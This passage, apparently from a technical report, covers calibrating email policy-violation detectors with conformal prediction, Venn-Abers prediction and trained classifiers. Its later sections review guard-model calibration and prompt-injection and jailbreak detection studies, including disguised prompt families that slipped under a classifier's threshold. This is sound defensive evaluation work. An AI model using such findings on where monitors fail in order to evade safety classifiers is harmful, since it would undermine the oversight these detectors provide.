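The benchmark suits the method, though, because a language model wrote up to 23 rewordings of each of 3,500 original prompts, so most stored prompts had close variants in the stream. Even so, when Schroeder and colleagues checked the shape of the curve for individual stored prompts in one run, the two prompts with the most labels had only 42 and 33 labels. Both curves looked roughly S-shaped, but this is weak evidence for an assumption the guarantee depends on. The guarantee also assumes that prompts arrive independently from an unchanging distribution.

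### Two re-tests of vCache

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* ported vCache's decision rule line by line and ran it on three datasets. The error rate stayed far below the target, but the cache answered only 0.1% to 3.6% of requests. On the chatbot prompts, where Schroeder and colleagues had reported 41% to 54%, it answered 1.2% to 3.6%.

The cause is a shortage of labels. The cache can reuse a stored prompt's answer only after at least four later requests have matched that prompt and gone to the model. The re-test stored every request, so rewordings of the same question spread their matches over many entries, and few entries reached four. The algorithm printed in the vCache paper stores a new prompt only when the old answer was wrong, which would concentrate the matches on fewer entries. This storage rule probably explains much of the difference, although another formula in the same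 paper stores every explored prompt.

The re-test also shows that the error rate over all requests can be low even when the error rate among cached answers is high. On Quora questions with a 7% error target, the cache answered 0.91% of requests, and wrong cached answers made up 0.74% of all requests. The system easily met its target, but about four in five of its cached answers were wrong according to the labels. The true share may be lower, because a human check of the study's benchmarks found that their labels overstate errors at high similarity.

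In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of vCache on questions that take two to four steps to look up in a knowledge base. Five small language models answered only 8% to 38% of these questions correctly. With error targets between 1% and 5%, the cache served answers to 6% to 26% of queries, and 62% to 92% of those answers were wrong.

This doesn't violate the guarantee, because vCache checks a stored answer against the model's new answer. If the model makes the same mistake twice, the stored answer counts as correct. The error rates of the cached answers closely matched those of the models. Zhou and colleagues used a smaller embedding model than the original study and say that a faithful replication would need a larger one and the original code. Changing the embedding model would not remove the cause of the errors.

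### One map per rule or exemplar

In a detector, a rule or an exemplar corresponds to the stored prompt, and sending an email to the officer corresponds to asking the model. If q is the probability that an email is a violation, and d is the maximum share of all emails that can be violations sent out unread, the officer has to read the email with probability at least 1 − d/q. With d = 0.1%, an email with a 2% chance of being a violation has to go to the officer at least 95% of the time.

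Because the choice is random, the company knows each email's chance of being read, so it can weight the labels and fit the curve without the bias that comes from labelling only flagged mail. But where q is at or below d, nobody has to read the emails, and the company would not find out if the detector's estimate had become too low. The officer should therefore still read a small random share of them.

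A detector would have to drop one detail of vCache. According to *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, the software starts each stored prompt with two invented observations: a wrong answer at similarity 0 and a right one at similarity 1. The second makes sense for a cache, since an identical question usually has the same answer, but in a detector it would push the probability for an exact copy of a known leak towards 1, the same fault as in beta calibration.

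Fitting a separate curve for each rule or exemplar requires many more labels than fitting one shared curve. With 25 labelled violations per curve, 20 rules need 500 violations, and 500 exemplars need 12,500. If 1% of emails break some rule, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 50,000 emails to find enough violations for the rules, and 1.25 million for the exemplars. A curve per rule may be feasible for a large company, but a curve per exemplar is realistic only for a few exemplars that match a lot of mail.

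Separate maps also give each email a probability for every rule, but the agent may need the chance that the email breaks at least one. If the probabilities for two rules are 20% and 30%, that chance is between 30% and 50%, depending on how often the violations coincide. It would be 44% if the violations were independent. The company can correct the combined probability by fitting one more map to it.

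### What supplies the labels

vCache gets its labels almost for free, because it has to ask the model anyway whenever it doesn't trust a stored answer. A detector has no equivalent. The officer's time is expensive, and a keyword search produces proxy labels that can calibrate the wrong quantity.

A language model is the obvious substitute. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether a stored answer suited a new question in 100 borderline cases, and it agreed with the human label in 99. This is encouraging, but with only 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. Judging whether an answer suits a question is also easier than judging whether someone had permission to send a file, because the text may not show whether they did. A curve fitted to the model's labels estimates how often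 that model would object, as in Zhou and colleagues' re-test.

Rules that rarely match any mail have a further problem, which is that they can change before anyone has enough labels. Zhou and colleagues derive how many checks a system needs before it can trust a stored item. To tell an item that is right with probability r₁ from one that is right with probability r₀, with a chance of at most δ of trusting a bad one, it needs about

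n = ln(1/δ) / [ r₁ ln(r₁/r₀) + (1 − r₁) ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)) ]

For r₁ = 0.95, r₀ = 0.80 and δ = 0.05, the number of checks needed is 3.0/0.094, or about 32. If changes come at random times, the system can rely on the item for a fraction e^(−w/c) of the time, where w is the time needed to collect the checks and c is the average time between changes.

Suppose the company changes each rule at random times, about once a year on average, and starts collecting labels again after each change. A rule that gets one labelled match a week needs 32 weeks to collect the 32 required for its own curve, so that curve is usable about 54% of the time. With one labelled match a month, it is usable 7% of the time.

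### Borrowing strength from other rules

A rule with few labels doesn't have to rely on them alone. The company can combine the rule's own share of violations with the share for all rules, and give the pooled share the weight of k extra emails:

estimate = (violations under the rule + k × pooled share) / (labelled emails under the rule + k)

Suppose the officer has labelled five emails with a cosine near 0.8 under a new rule, and four are violations. With a pooled share of 50% and k = 10, the estimate is (4 + 5)/(5 + 10) = 60%. After 50 emails with 40 violations, the estimate is 75%, closer to the rule's own share of 80%.

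The right value of k depends on how much the rules differ. If the share of violations at this cosine ranged from 20% to 80% across rules, k should be about two, meaning that the pooled share counts for as much as two emails, and the estimate from five emails would be 72%. If every rule's share were between 45% and 55%, k should be in the hundreds. Estimating this spread requires a fair number of rules with many labels each.

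The same idea works for whole curves, most simply as a logistic regression with one slope for all rules and a separate offset for each. Each rule then needs only enough labels to estimate its offset, and its average predicted probability matches its observed share of violations in the calibration set. A penalty on the differences between offsets pulls the offsets of rules with few labels towards the average. The shared slope is still an assumption, and it will be wrong for a rule where cosine similarity is unrelated to violation.

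The Cosine Adapter's network learns from other queries, so it can predict a curve for a query that has no labels. However, Walmart trained it on 700,000 queries, and a company with 20 rules could not train such a network reliably. Another option is a single model with more inputs than the cosine. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* describes a system by Atalar and colleagues (2026) that uses several features of a pair to predict whether reusing an answer is acceptable. In multi-turn conversations, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for embedding distance.

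### Multicalibration

The company may want probabilities that are calibrated not only for each rule but also for each department, each language, and mail to outside addresses. With 20 rules, 10 departments and 5 languages, a separate curve for every combination would mean 1,000 curves. Multicalibration instead requires one predictor to be approximately calibrated within each group on a list, and the groups can overlap. Here the list would have 35 groups, one for each rule, department and language.

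A standard way to achieve this is to start with any map and correct it repeatedly. The software looks for a group and a predicted probability at which the observed share of violations clearly differs from the prediction, shifts the prediction for those emails by the difference, and searches again. Each shift lowers the Brier score by mΔ², where m is the fraction of all emails affected and Δ is the difference. Because the Brier score cannot fall below zero, the process must eventually stop if the software ignores very small groups and differences.

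In the example with two rules, each rule covers half the emails, and the pooled prediction is off by 0.3 for each. Correcting the prediction for one rule lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. Correcting both lowers it from 0.25 to 0.16, the same score that two separate maps give.

The method can also use facts that the cosine doesn't reflect. If emails to outside addresses were added as a group, the method would raise the probability for the outsider email and lower it for the colleague email, even if their cosines were identical. Someone has to think of that group and supply the recipient addresses, because the method only checks the groups on its list.

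Corrections for individual groups are less reliable when the groups are small. In a group of 30 emails, a difference of ten percentage points may be chance, and correcting for it would then make the probabilities less accurate. The company should test each correction on labels it didn't use to find the difference, and make no correction for groups with very few labels. If it only needs to limit false alarms under each rule, it can set a conformal threshold per rule, which requires labelled permitted emails but no labelled violations.

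## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it does not

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that compare a new case's score with the scores of past cases. Its guarantees don't require the scores to follow a particular distribution, such as the normal curves behind Platt's formula. For a detector, the simplest version limits the share of permitted emails that trigger an alarm.

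### Ranking a new email among permitted ones

The company collects n emails that the officer has confirmed as permitted and computes their cosine scores S₁ to Sₙ. A new email with score S gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of permitted calibration scores at least as high as S) / (n + 1)

If 7 of 999 permitted emails score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. A detector with a 1% level flags every email whose p-value is 1% or less, so it flags this one.

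The bound on false alarms follows from the assumption that the new permitted email and the n old ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

1. If no two scores are equal, the new permitted email is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, or any other rank among the n + 1. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).
2. The p-value is k/(n + 1) exactly when the new email has the k-th highest score.
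3. The p-value is therefore at most α with probability ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is never more than α.

Ties only make the method more cautious, because every tied calibration email counts as "at least as high" and raises the p-value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the same bound for any class of cases. The bound holds for any scoring method and sample size.

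Because of the rounding in the third step, a level of 1% needs at least 99 permitted emails. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 98 emails it is 1/99, just above 1%, so the detector never flags anything. With 99 it can flag an email that scores higher than all of them. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the rounded fraction as a lower bound on the false-positive rate, so with 150 emails the rate is 1/151, or 0.66%, which is below the 1% allowed.

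As with a calibration map, the operator has to freeze the scoring method first and rescore the permitted emails after any change to it.

If the company takes those emails from mail that an earlier detector released, it leaves out the harmless emails with the highest scores. New harmless emails will then look more unusual than they are, and the false-positive rate can exceed 1%.

### Recall and the probability of a violation

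The proof makes no assumptions about violations, so the company needs no labelled leaks. But the method doesn't guarantee any level of recall, and the bound would hold even if the similarity scores were replaced with random numbers.

In the earlier example with normal distributions, a 1% level puts the threshold at about 0.716, which catches 37% of leaks. With an inverted score like the one in Frias's drift guard, the same level would catch fewer than one violation in a thousand if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

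A p-value of 0.8% means that at most 0.8% of permitted emails would get a p-value that low. It is not the probability that the email is permitted. To calculate the probability of violation with Bayes' rule, we also need the base rate of violations and the distribution of their scores.

For example, with a false-positive rate of 1%, a recall of 87.5% and a base rate of 1%, only 47% of the alerts are violations, even though the conformal bound holds exactly. One advantage of a p-value over a calibrated probability is that its bound still holds when only the base rate changes, because the proof uses only permitted emails.

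### One calibration set, many emails

The 1% bound applies to the false-positive rate averaged over all the calibration sets the company could have drawn. The company uses only one, and an unlucky draw can keep the rate above 1% for as long as that set is in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for continuous scores and independent cases, the rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

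| Permitted calibration emails | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 percentage points |
| 999 | 1% | 0.31 percentage points |
| 1,999 | 1% | 0.22 percentage points |

With 99 emails, the false-positive rate exceeds 2% for about one company in seven. A company that wants more certainty can collect 230 permitted emails and flag only what outscores all of them. The chance that its true false-positive rate is above 1% is then 0.99²³⁰, or about 10%. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, for 90% of calibration sets, they are valid at every significance level at once. With 1,000 calibration cases, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

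The same paper shows how to limit the share of false alarms among the alerts, which is closer to what the officer cares about. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m emails, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k emails with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of permitted emails among the flagged emails is at most α, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

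This bound needs no estimate of the base rate, but meeting it can mean missing almost all violations. In the normal example, with 100 leaks in a batch of 10,000 emails and a limit of 10% false alerts, the method detects about two leaks. The p-values would have to be as low as 0.00002, which requires about 50,000 permitted emails for calibration. The limit holds on average over batches and doesn't give the probability that any particular flagged email is a violation.

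### ConformalGuard and coarse scores

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal p-values on real email, using scores from language-model classifiers instead of cosines. The researchers trained BERT to detect unwanted mail. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two larger models since replaced by newer ones, for the probability that an email was phishing.

The dataset contained 39,935 public emails. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 malicious or unwanted ones, and a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails was used for conformal calibration. Spam made up 71% of the unwanted mail in the full dataset, so the task was broader than detecting phishing.

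The study compared four ways to reach a false-positive rate of 1%: a raw threshold, temperature scaling, isotonic regression and conformal p-values. The first three used a validation set to choose the threshold.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, raw threshold | False-positive rate, conformal | Recall, raw threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
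| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.887 | 0.564 |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the raw threshold. Claude returned only values such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. An order-preserving curve cannot split tied scores, so the cutoff fell between the same two neighbouring values each time.

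Conformal p-values can't separate emails with the same score either, which explains GPT-4o's low recall. One possible cutoff flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and the next flagged 1.5%. To stay within the 1% limit, the method had to use the stricter cutoff, leaving most of the allowance unused. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this scorer for a 1% target. When they sampled three GPT-4o answers at random for each email and averaged them, the number of distinct scores rose to 105 and recall rose to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

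Breaking ties at random raised recall further, to 0.800. But 17% of the decisions then depended on the random number, so the same email could be held one day and sent the next.

The raw threshold may have failed partly because of how it handled ties. A threshold that flags at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails is very unlikely to flag 4% of 3,911 similar emails by chance. More likely, the threshold equaled a score that many emails shared, so it flagged all of them. An operator could have avoided this by raising the threshold to the next score.

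The large gap between the methods therefore need not appear with cosines, which can take many values. BERT's scores are the closest comparison in the study, and the raw threshold already met the target with them. Conformal calibration still reduced BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails in a simulation with 2% unwanted mail. Cosines can also have ties, for example if the software rounds them heavily or the company sends thousands of copies of one standard letter.

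Even BERT missed the target when the source of legitimate mail changed. Bista and colleagues calibrated it on emails from the energy company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a collection for testing spam filters. The false-positive rate was 0.021, or about 17 of 801 emails, compared with 0.011 when the calibration and test emails both came from SpamAssassin.

They also bound the false-positive rate under such changes. If ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of legitimate mail (the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event), the false-positive rate is at most α + ε. This bound can be too loose to help. In the earlier example of a new office that often quotes the rule, the actual false-positive rate rises from 1% to 13%, but the bound is 46%.

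### Testing for "unrelated" instead of "permitted"

*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) does use cosines. It compares defences that stop language models from reproducing protected books. To detect answers that retell a passage in other words, it embeds the answer and the passage with all-MiniLM-L6 and flags the answer if their cosine is above 0.625.

To set that threshold, they compared 500 passages from the protected books with 500 from other books. The cosines had a mean of about 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they followed a normal distribution, only 0.1% would be more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and

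0.33 + 3.09 × 0.095 ≈ 0.62

The real distribution appears to have a heavier tail than the normal curve. Alshehyari and colleagues report a false-positive rate of up to 0.4% on the calibration data itself, four times the intended level. A conformal p-value would replace the normal curve with a count of how many comparison pairs score at least as high. A level of 0.1% would require at least 999 exchangeable pairs, and pairs that reuse the same passage don't count as separate cases.

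The larger problem is that the p-value tests whether two texts are unrelated, and a better estimate of the tail wouldn't change that. A permitted answer can be closely related to a protected passage. For example, a correct answer to a question about who Jonathan Harker is in *Dracula* will share names and events with the novel. Alshehyari and colleagues call their threshold a screening rule and say it doesn't settle whether copying is illegal.

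In the email example, the colleague email would look extreme next to canteen menus and meeting invitations but might look ordinary next to permitted emails about customer records. A company that calibrates on random unrelated text will get a low false-positive rate on that kind of text, but may still hold much of the sales department's daily mail.

The cosine similarity to expect between unrelated texts depends on the population they are drawn from. With the same embedding model, Parupudi's random pairs had an average cosine of 0.018, compared with 0.33 for passages from different novels. Novels share a style and many subjects, so passages from two of them are more alike than a random pair of texts.

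### Departments, rules and changing mail

A detector can keep its overall false-positive rate at 1% while flagging 8% of the legal department's permitted mail. Group-wise, or Mondrian, conformal prediction prevents this by ranking each new email only against permitted emails from its own group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false-positive bound then holds in every group. The groups must be fixed in advance, and the cases within each must be exchangeable. A 1% level also requires at least 99 permitted emails from each group, which is a total of 990 for ten departments.

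The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to every individual email. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if inputs never repeat exactly, a method that guarantees coverage for each possible input can do no better than one that ignores the data.

False alarms add up across rules. If each of 20 rules has a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, as many as 20% of permitted emails could trigger at least one rule. Lowering the rate to 0.05% per rule keeps the total at or below 1%, but calibrating each rule then takes at least 1,999 permitted emails. An email that breaks none of the rules can be used to calibrate all 20.

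Weighted conformal prediction deals with a known change in the mix of mail. Each calibration email gets a weight w, the ratio of how common such emails are now to how common they were in the calibration set. The p-value becomes

p = (w of the new email + total w of calibration emails scoring at least as high) / (w of the new email + total w of all calibration emails)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 permitted calibration emails came from sales and 100 from legal, and the two departments now send equal amounts. Each email is weighted by its department's current share divided by its calibration share, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for sales and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for legal. If 5 sales emails and 8 legal emails score at least as high as a new legal email, its p-value is 1.4% without weights and 4.8% with them. The weighted p-value is valid if the weights are right and permitted mail within each department has the same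 score distribution as before.

Companies often don't know the new mix of groups. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to estimate which group each new case belongs to, then weight the groups by its probabilities. Their proof requires this classifier to be perfect or at least multicalibrated across the possible mixes. In tests on images from 26 groups, the method kept its coverage (the share of cases whose prediction set contains the correct label) near the 95% target, while the standard method fell short on some mixes.

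They also tried a version that needs no group labels. It keeps the calibration cases whose embeddings are most similar to the new case and gives the closest ones more weight. It worked for most mixes, but it has no proven guarantee. Using it for a policy detector would also require assuming that emails with similar embeddings come from the same kind of mail, which is plausible for topic but much less certain for permission.

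Weights based on the mix of inputs are not enough if the inputs change within each class. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports an experiment that changed the appearance of handwritten digits and added noise while keeping the proportion of each digit the same. With a threshold set on the original images, coverage under the strongest change was 24%, against a target of 80%. The new office that quotes the rule is a similar case, so it needs its own permitted emails for calibration.

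Adaptive methods give up on a fixed calibration set and correct the threshold as they go. One simple rule raises the cosine threshold by 0.0099 after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.0001 after each permitted email that passes. After T permitted emails and F false alarms, the threshold has moved by 0.01F − 0.0001T. Dividing by 0.01T gives

F/T − 0.01 = (total movement of the threshold) / (0.01T)

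Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the threshold can't drift far, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the threshold has moved by 0.05 after 10,000 permitted emails, the false-positive rate is within 0.05 percentage points of 1%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, a method of this kind, and describes it as controlling long-run risk without distributional assumptions.

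The rule needs prompt feedback instead of exchangeability. The officer already reads every flagged email, so they see each false alarm. If leaks are rare, the company can count released emails as permitted with little error. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a sudden change in the mail could still cause a week of excess false alarms before the threshold adjusts.

### Limiting missed violations

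A company that worries more about leaks than delays can calibrate on violations instead. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues present as a generalisation of conformal prediction, bounds the average of any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and never increases as the detector becomes stricter. Let the loss be 1 for a missed leak and 0 for a caught one. With n labelled leaks, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

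(missed leaks + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 25 labelled leaks and a limit of 10% on missed leaks, the detector is allowed to miss one of the 25, since 2/26 is 7.7% and 3/26 is 11.5%. In the normal example, this puts the threshold at around 0.62, where the detector flags about 30% of permitted emails. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 labelled leaks. The limit holds only if new leaks are exchangeable with the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover leaks that someone has worded to avoid the detector.

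The loss can also reflect severity, for example the share of the customer database that a missed email exposes. The meaning of the guarantee depends on which cases enter the average. If the operator calibrates on all emails instead of only on leaks, the limit applies to missed leaks as a share of all emails, much like vCache's error guarantee. If 1% of emails are leaks, a detector that never flags anything would then meet a 1% limit.

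Wang and colleagues calibrate on positive cases in this way to set a target recall for detecting false answers from a language model. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) also limits the missed-attack rate, but its detector is a language model that reads a policy and blocks or allows each request. The method searches for a system prompt that allows as many harmless requests as possible while keeping that rate below a certified limit. This is harder than choosing a threshold because prompts have no natural order from lenient to strict.

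### Venn-Abers prediction

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced a method in this family that does return probabilities of violation. It builds on isotonic regression. For each new email, the software fits an isotonic curve twice to the labelled emails plus the new one, first with the new email labelled as permitted and then as a violation. The new email's two fitted values, p₀ and p₁, form an interval.

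The six emails from the earlier example have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of rising cosine. We add a seventh email with a higher cosine than any of them.

- If the new email is permitted, the sequence ends in 1, 1, 0. The algorithm pools these three values, so p₀ = 2/3.
- If it is a violation, nothing after the fourth email is out of order, so p₁ = 1.

The interval runs from 0.67 to 1. Manokhin and Grønhaug give the usual formula for reducing it to one number, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.75 here. Plain isotonic regression would have given 1.

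Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the endpoint that matches the email's true label is perfectly calibrated. This holds because, in whichever of the two fits uses the correct label, each pooled value equals the share of violations in its group, and by exchangeability the new email is equally likely to be any member of the data. But the operator doesn't know the true label, so they can't tell which endpoint is the calibrated one.

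The theorem does not guarantee that the Venn-Abers interval contains the true probability, although Manokhin and Grønhaug describe it that way. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) explains why, using a case in which all emails fall into one group. If 10 of 1,000 labelled emails are violations, the Venn-Abers interval runs from 10/1,001 to 11/1,001, or about 1.0% to 1.1%. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate, based on the same data, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

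The interval's width is still useful as a warning that there may be too little calibration data. According to *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval widens when there is little data and isotonic regression overfits. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the interval shrinks towards a single value as the calibration set grows.

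Venn-Abers prediction needs labelled examples of both violations and permitted emails, and the combined set must be exchangeable with new mail. A change in the base rate of violations therefore breaks its guarantee, though it does not break the bound on false alarms.

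## How trained moderation classifiers compare

A company that has labelled enough emails to fit a curve to the cosine could use the same emails to train a classifier on the whole embedding. The classifier needs more labels than the curve but takes almost no extra compute to run. A slower option is a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a text is safe.

### One fixed direction or a learned one

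Suppose every embedding has length 1, so that the cosine between an email x and an exemplar e is the dot product e · x. Platt's curve on that cosine is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(e · x) + b)))

Logistic regression on the whole embedding is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in the embedding. The two formulas are the same when w = ae. A cosine detector with one exemplar is therefore a logistic regression whose weights are fixed in advance, apart from a common factor. With embeddings of 384 numbers, fitting Platt's curve means choosing two numbers, and fitting the full logistic regression means choosing 385.

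Choosing the weights freely helps when the exemplar's embedding mostly reflects the topic. In a simplified example, embeddings have only two numbers, where the first reflects how much a text is about customer records and the second reflects whether data leaves the company. The rule's embedding is (0.96, 0.28), and the trained classifier has weights (0, 10) and b = 0.

| Email | Embedding | Cosine with the rule | Probability from the classifier |
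|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in the rule's own words | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Harmless email on the same topic | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Reworded leak | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 | above 0.99 |

No cosine threshold flags both leaks and releases the harmless email, but the classifier easily separates the leaks from the harmless email. It can do this only because the embedding contains the relevant fact, so it could not tell the outsider email from the colleague email without their addresses.

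A detector that takes the largest of several cosines flags a separate region around each exemplar, while logistic regression divides all emails with one flat boundary, so the detector is not a special case of logistic regression. Separate regions can suit a company whose leaks fall into several unrelated kinds. A compromise is to use the cosines with k exemplars as the inputs to a logistic regression, which requires fitting only k + 1 numbers. Exemplars of permitted mail can then get negative weights.

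The full classifier's extra freedom makes it more likely to overfit when there are few labels. In 384 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate up to 385 emails perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random. A company with 300 labelled emails could therefore train a classifier that scores perfectly on them but does no better than chance on new ones. To reduce this risk, the company needs to penalize large weights during training and use separate emails for testing and calibration.

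### Reflex-Guard

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on embeddings from BGE-small, a compact model that produces 384 numbers per text. The training set had 13,000 harmful prompts from one collection and 13,000 benign prompts from another. The test set had 2,568 harmful prompts from three further collections and 2,000 benign prompts from the same source as the benign training prompts.

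Logistic regression, which learns a single direction, had a precision of 93.6%, a recall of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.4% at a threshold of 0.25. The best classifier, which combines many decision trees and can learn a much more flexible boundary, did only slightly better, with a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 95.9%.

The precision was measured on a test set in which more than half the prompts are harmful. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, about 15% of alerts would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate. The classifier's probabilities also need correcting for the base rate, because it was trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Even if it were perfectly calibrated on such data, an output of 0.25 would mean about a 0.3% probability of harm when 1% of prompts are harmful.

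The scores also depended heavily on the method used to disguise a harmful prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested the tree-based classifier on three families of disguised prompts, whose average scores were 0.79, 0.63 and 0.05. The threshold of 0.25 caught every prompt in the first two families and none of the 60 in the third. They report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all 60, and they suggest choosing the threshold according to the family. This requires identifying a prompt's family before determining whether the prompt is harmful.

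Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. A precision of 95.2% implies about 124 false alarms among the 2,000 benign prompts, yet the highest score reported for any benign prompt is 0.027, which is below the threshold. Most scores in the third family are reported as between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. All the benign prompts also came from one collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection's style.

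### The same embeddings in harder tests

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) evaluated logistic regression on embeddings from the same model. The classifier was trained on 694 prompts, 190 of them benign, and tested on four sets of prompts. The last column of the table comes from applying Bayes' rule to the recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | Precision if 1% of prompts are attacks |
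|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.93 | 51% | 71% | 34% |
| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.83 | 19% | 41% | 16% |
| New benchmark of prompt injections | 0.80 | 6% | 24% | 6% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 0.65 | 1.4% | 10% | 1.4% |

The classifier in the last row was hardly better than flagging prompts at random. The second and third rows have almost the same AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate differs by a factor of three. The small training set may explain part of the gap between these results and Reflex-Guard's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new sources.

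Fine-tuning a whole language model usually worked better, though no detector was best on all four sets. At a 1% false-positive rate, fine-tuned DeBERTa reached a recall of 74%, 34%, 10% and 35% on the four sets, although the last figure varied widely with the choice of training prompts. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 23% on the last set, far above the embedding classifier.

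Even these rates are optimistic for an operator, because Akinrele and Gowda read them off each test set's curve of recall against false positives. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing new prompts and could get a very different false-positive rate.

### Benign cases on the same topic

A classifier learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples. If all the violations concern drugs or weapons and none of the permitted cases do, it can separate them by topic alone.

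Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) showed this in *Before Retrieval Begins*, using agents that could fetch a web page. They trained a probe, a logistic regression on the language model's internal state just before the model decides whether to call the tool. The probe distinguished harmful requests that led to a call from neutral versions without the harmful topic or action, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 across six language models.

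The researchers then had GPT-4o write 296 benign requests on the same harmful topics, with goals such as protection, education or fact-checking. The probe flagged 91% to 100% of them at its original threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged only 5% of benign requests, it caught 19% to 86% of the harmful cases, depending on the language model.

Adding topic-matched benign requests to the training data mostly solved the problem. The retrained classifiers caught at least 98.4% of harmful cases at a 5% false-positive rate. A classifier that used only short character sequences from the request did about as well as the probe.

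This is strong evidence that training data needs permitted cases on the same topics as the violations, but weaker evidence that the retrained classifier has learned what makes a request a violation. The harmful requests came from an existing benchmark and a language model wrote the benign ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two writing styles apart. Frias's combination of cosine and word overlap also looked good until he tested it on separately written texts. For the email rule, the company should train on real permitted emails about customer records, including ones to outside firms that have signed an agreement.

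### How well guard models are calibrated

Guard models usually output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Rescaling the probabilities of those two words to sum to 1 gives a probability that the text is unsafe.

In an early study, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how well the probabilities from nine guard models were calibrated on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging responses (MD-Judge). Most of the models were overconfident, and several gave most of their answers with at least 90% confidence.

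Calibration error varies widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE for prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. On a set of disguised prompts, it classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

Recalibration had mixed results. Liu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. Llama Guard's average ECE for responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration needs no labels because it estimates a guard's bias from its output on a blank input, then corrects for it. On prompts, it slightly lowered average ECE for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

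In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) got much better results from temperature scaling than Liu and colleagues did, cutting the ECE of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The difference probably comes more from the calibration data than from the models. Hu fitted the temperature on half of a pooled set of test items and measured the error on the other half, while Liu and colleagues had to apply theirs to new benchmarks.

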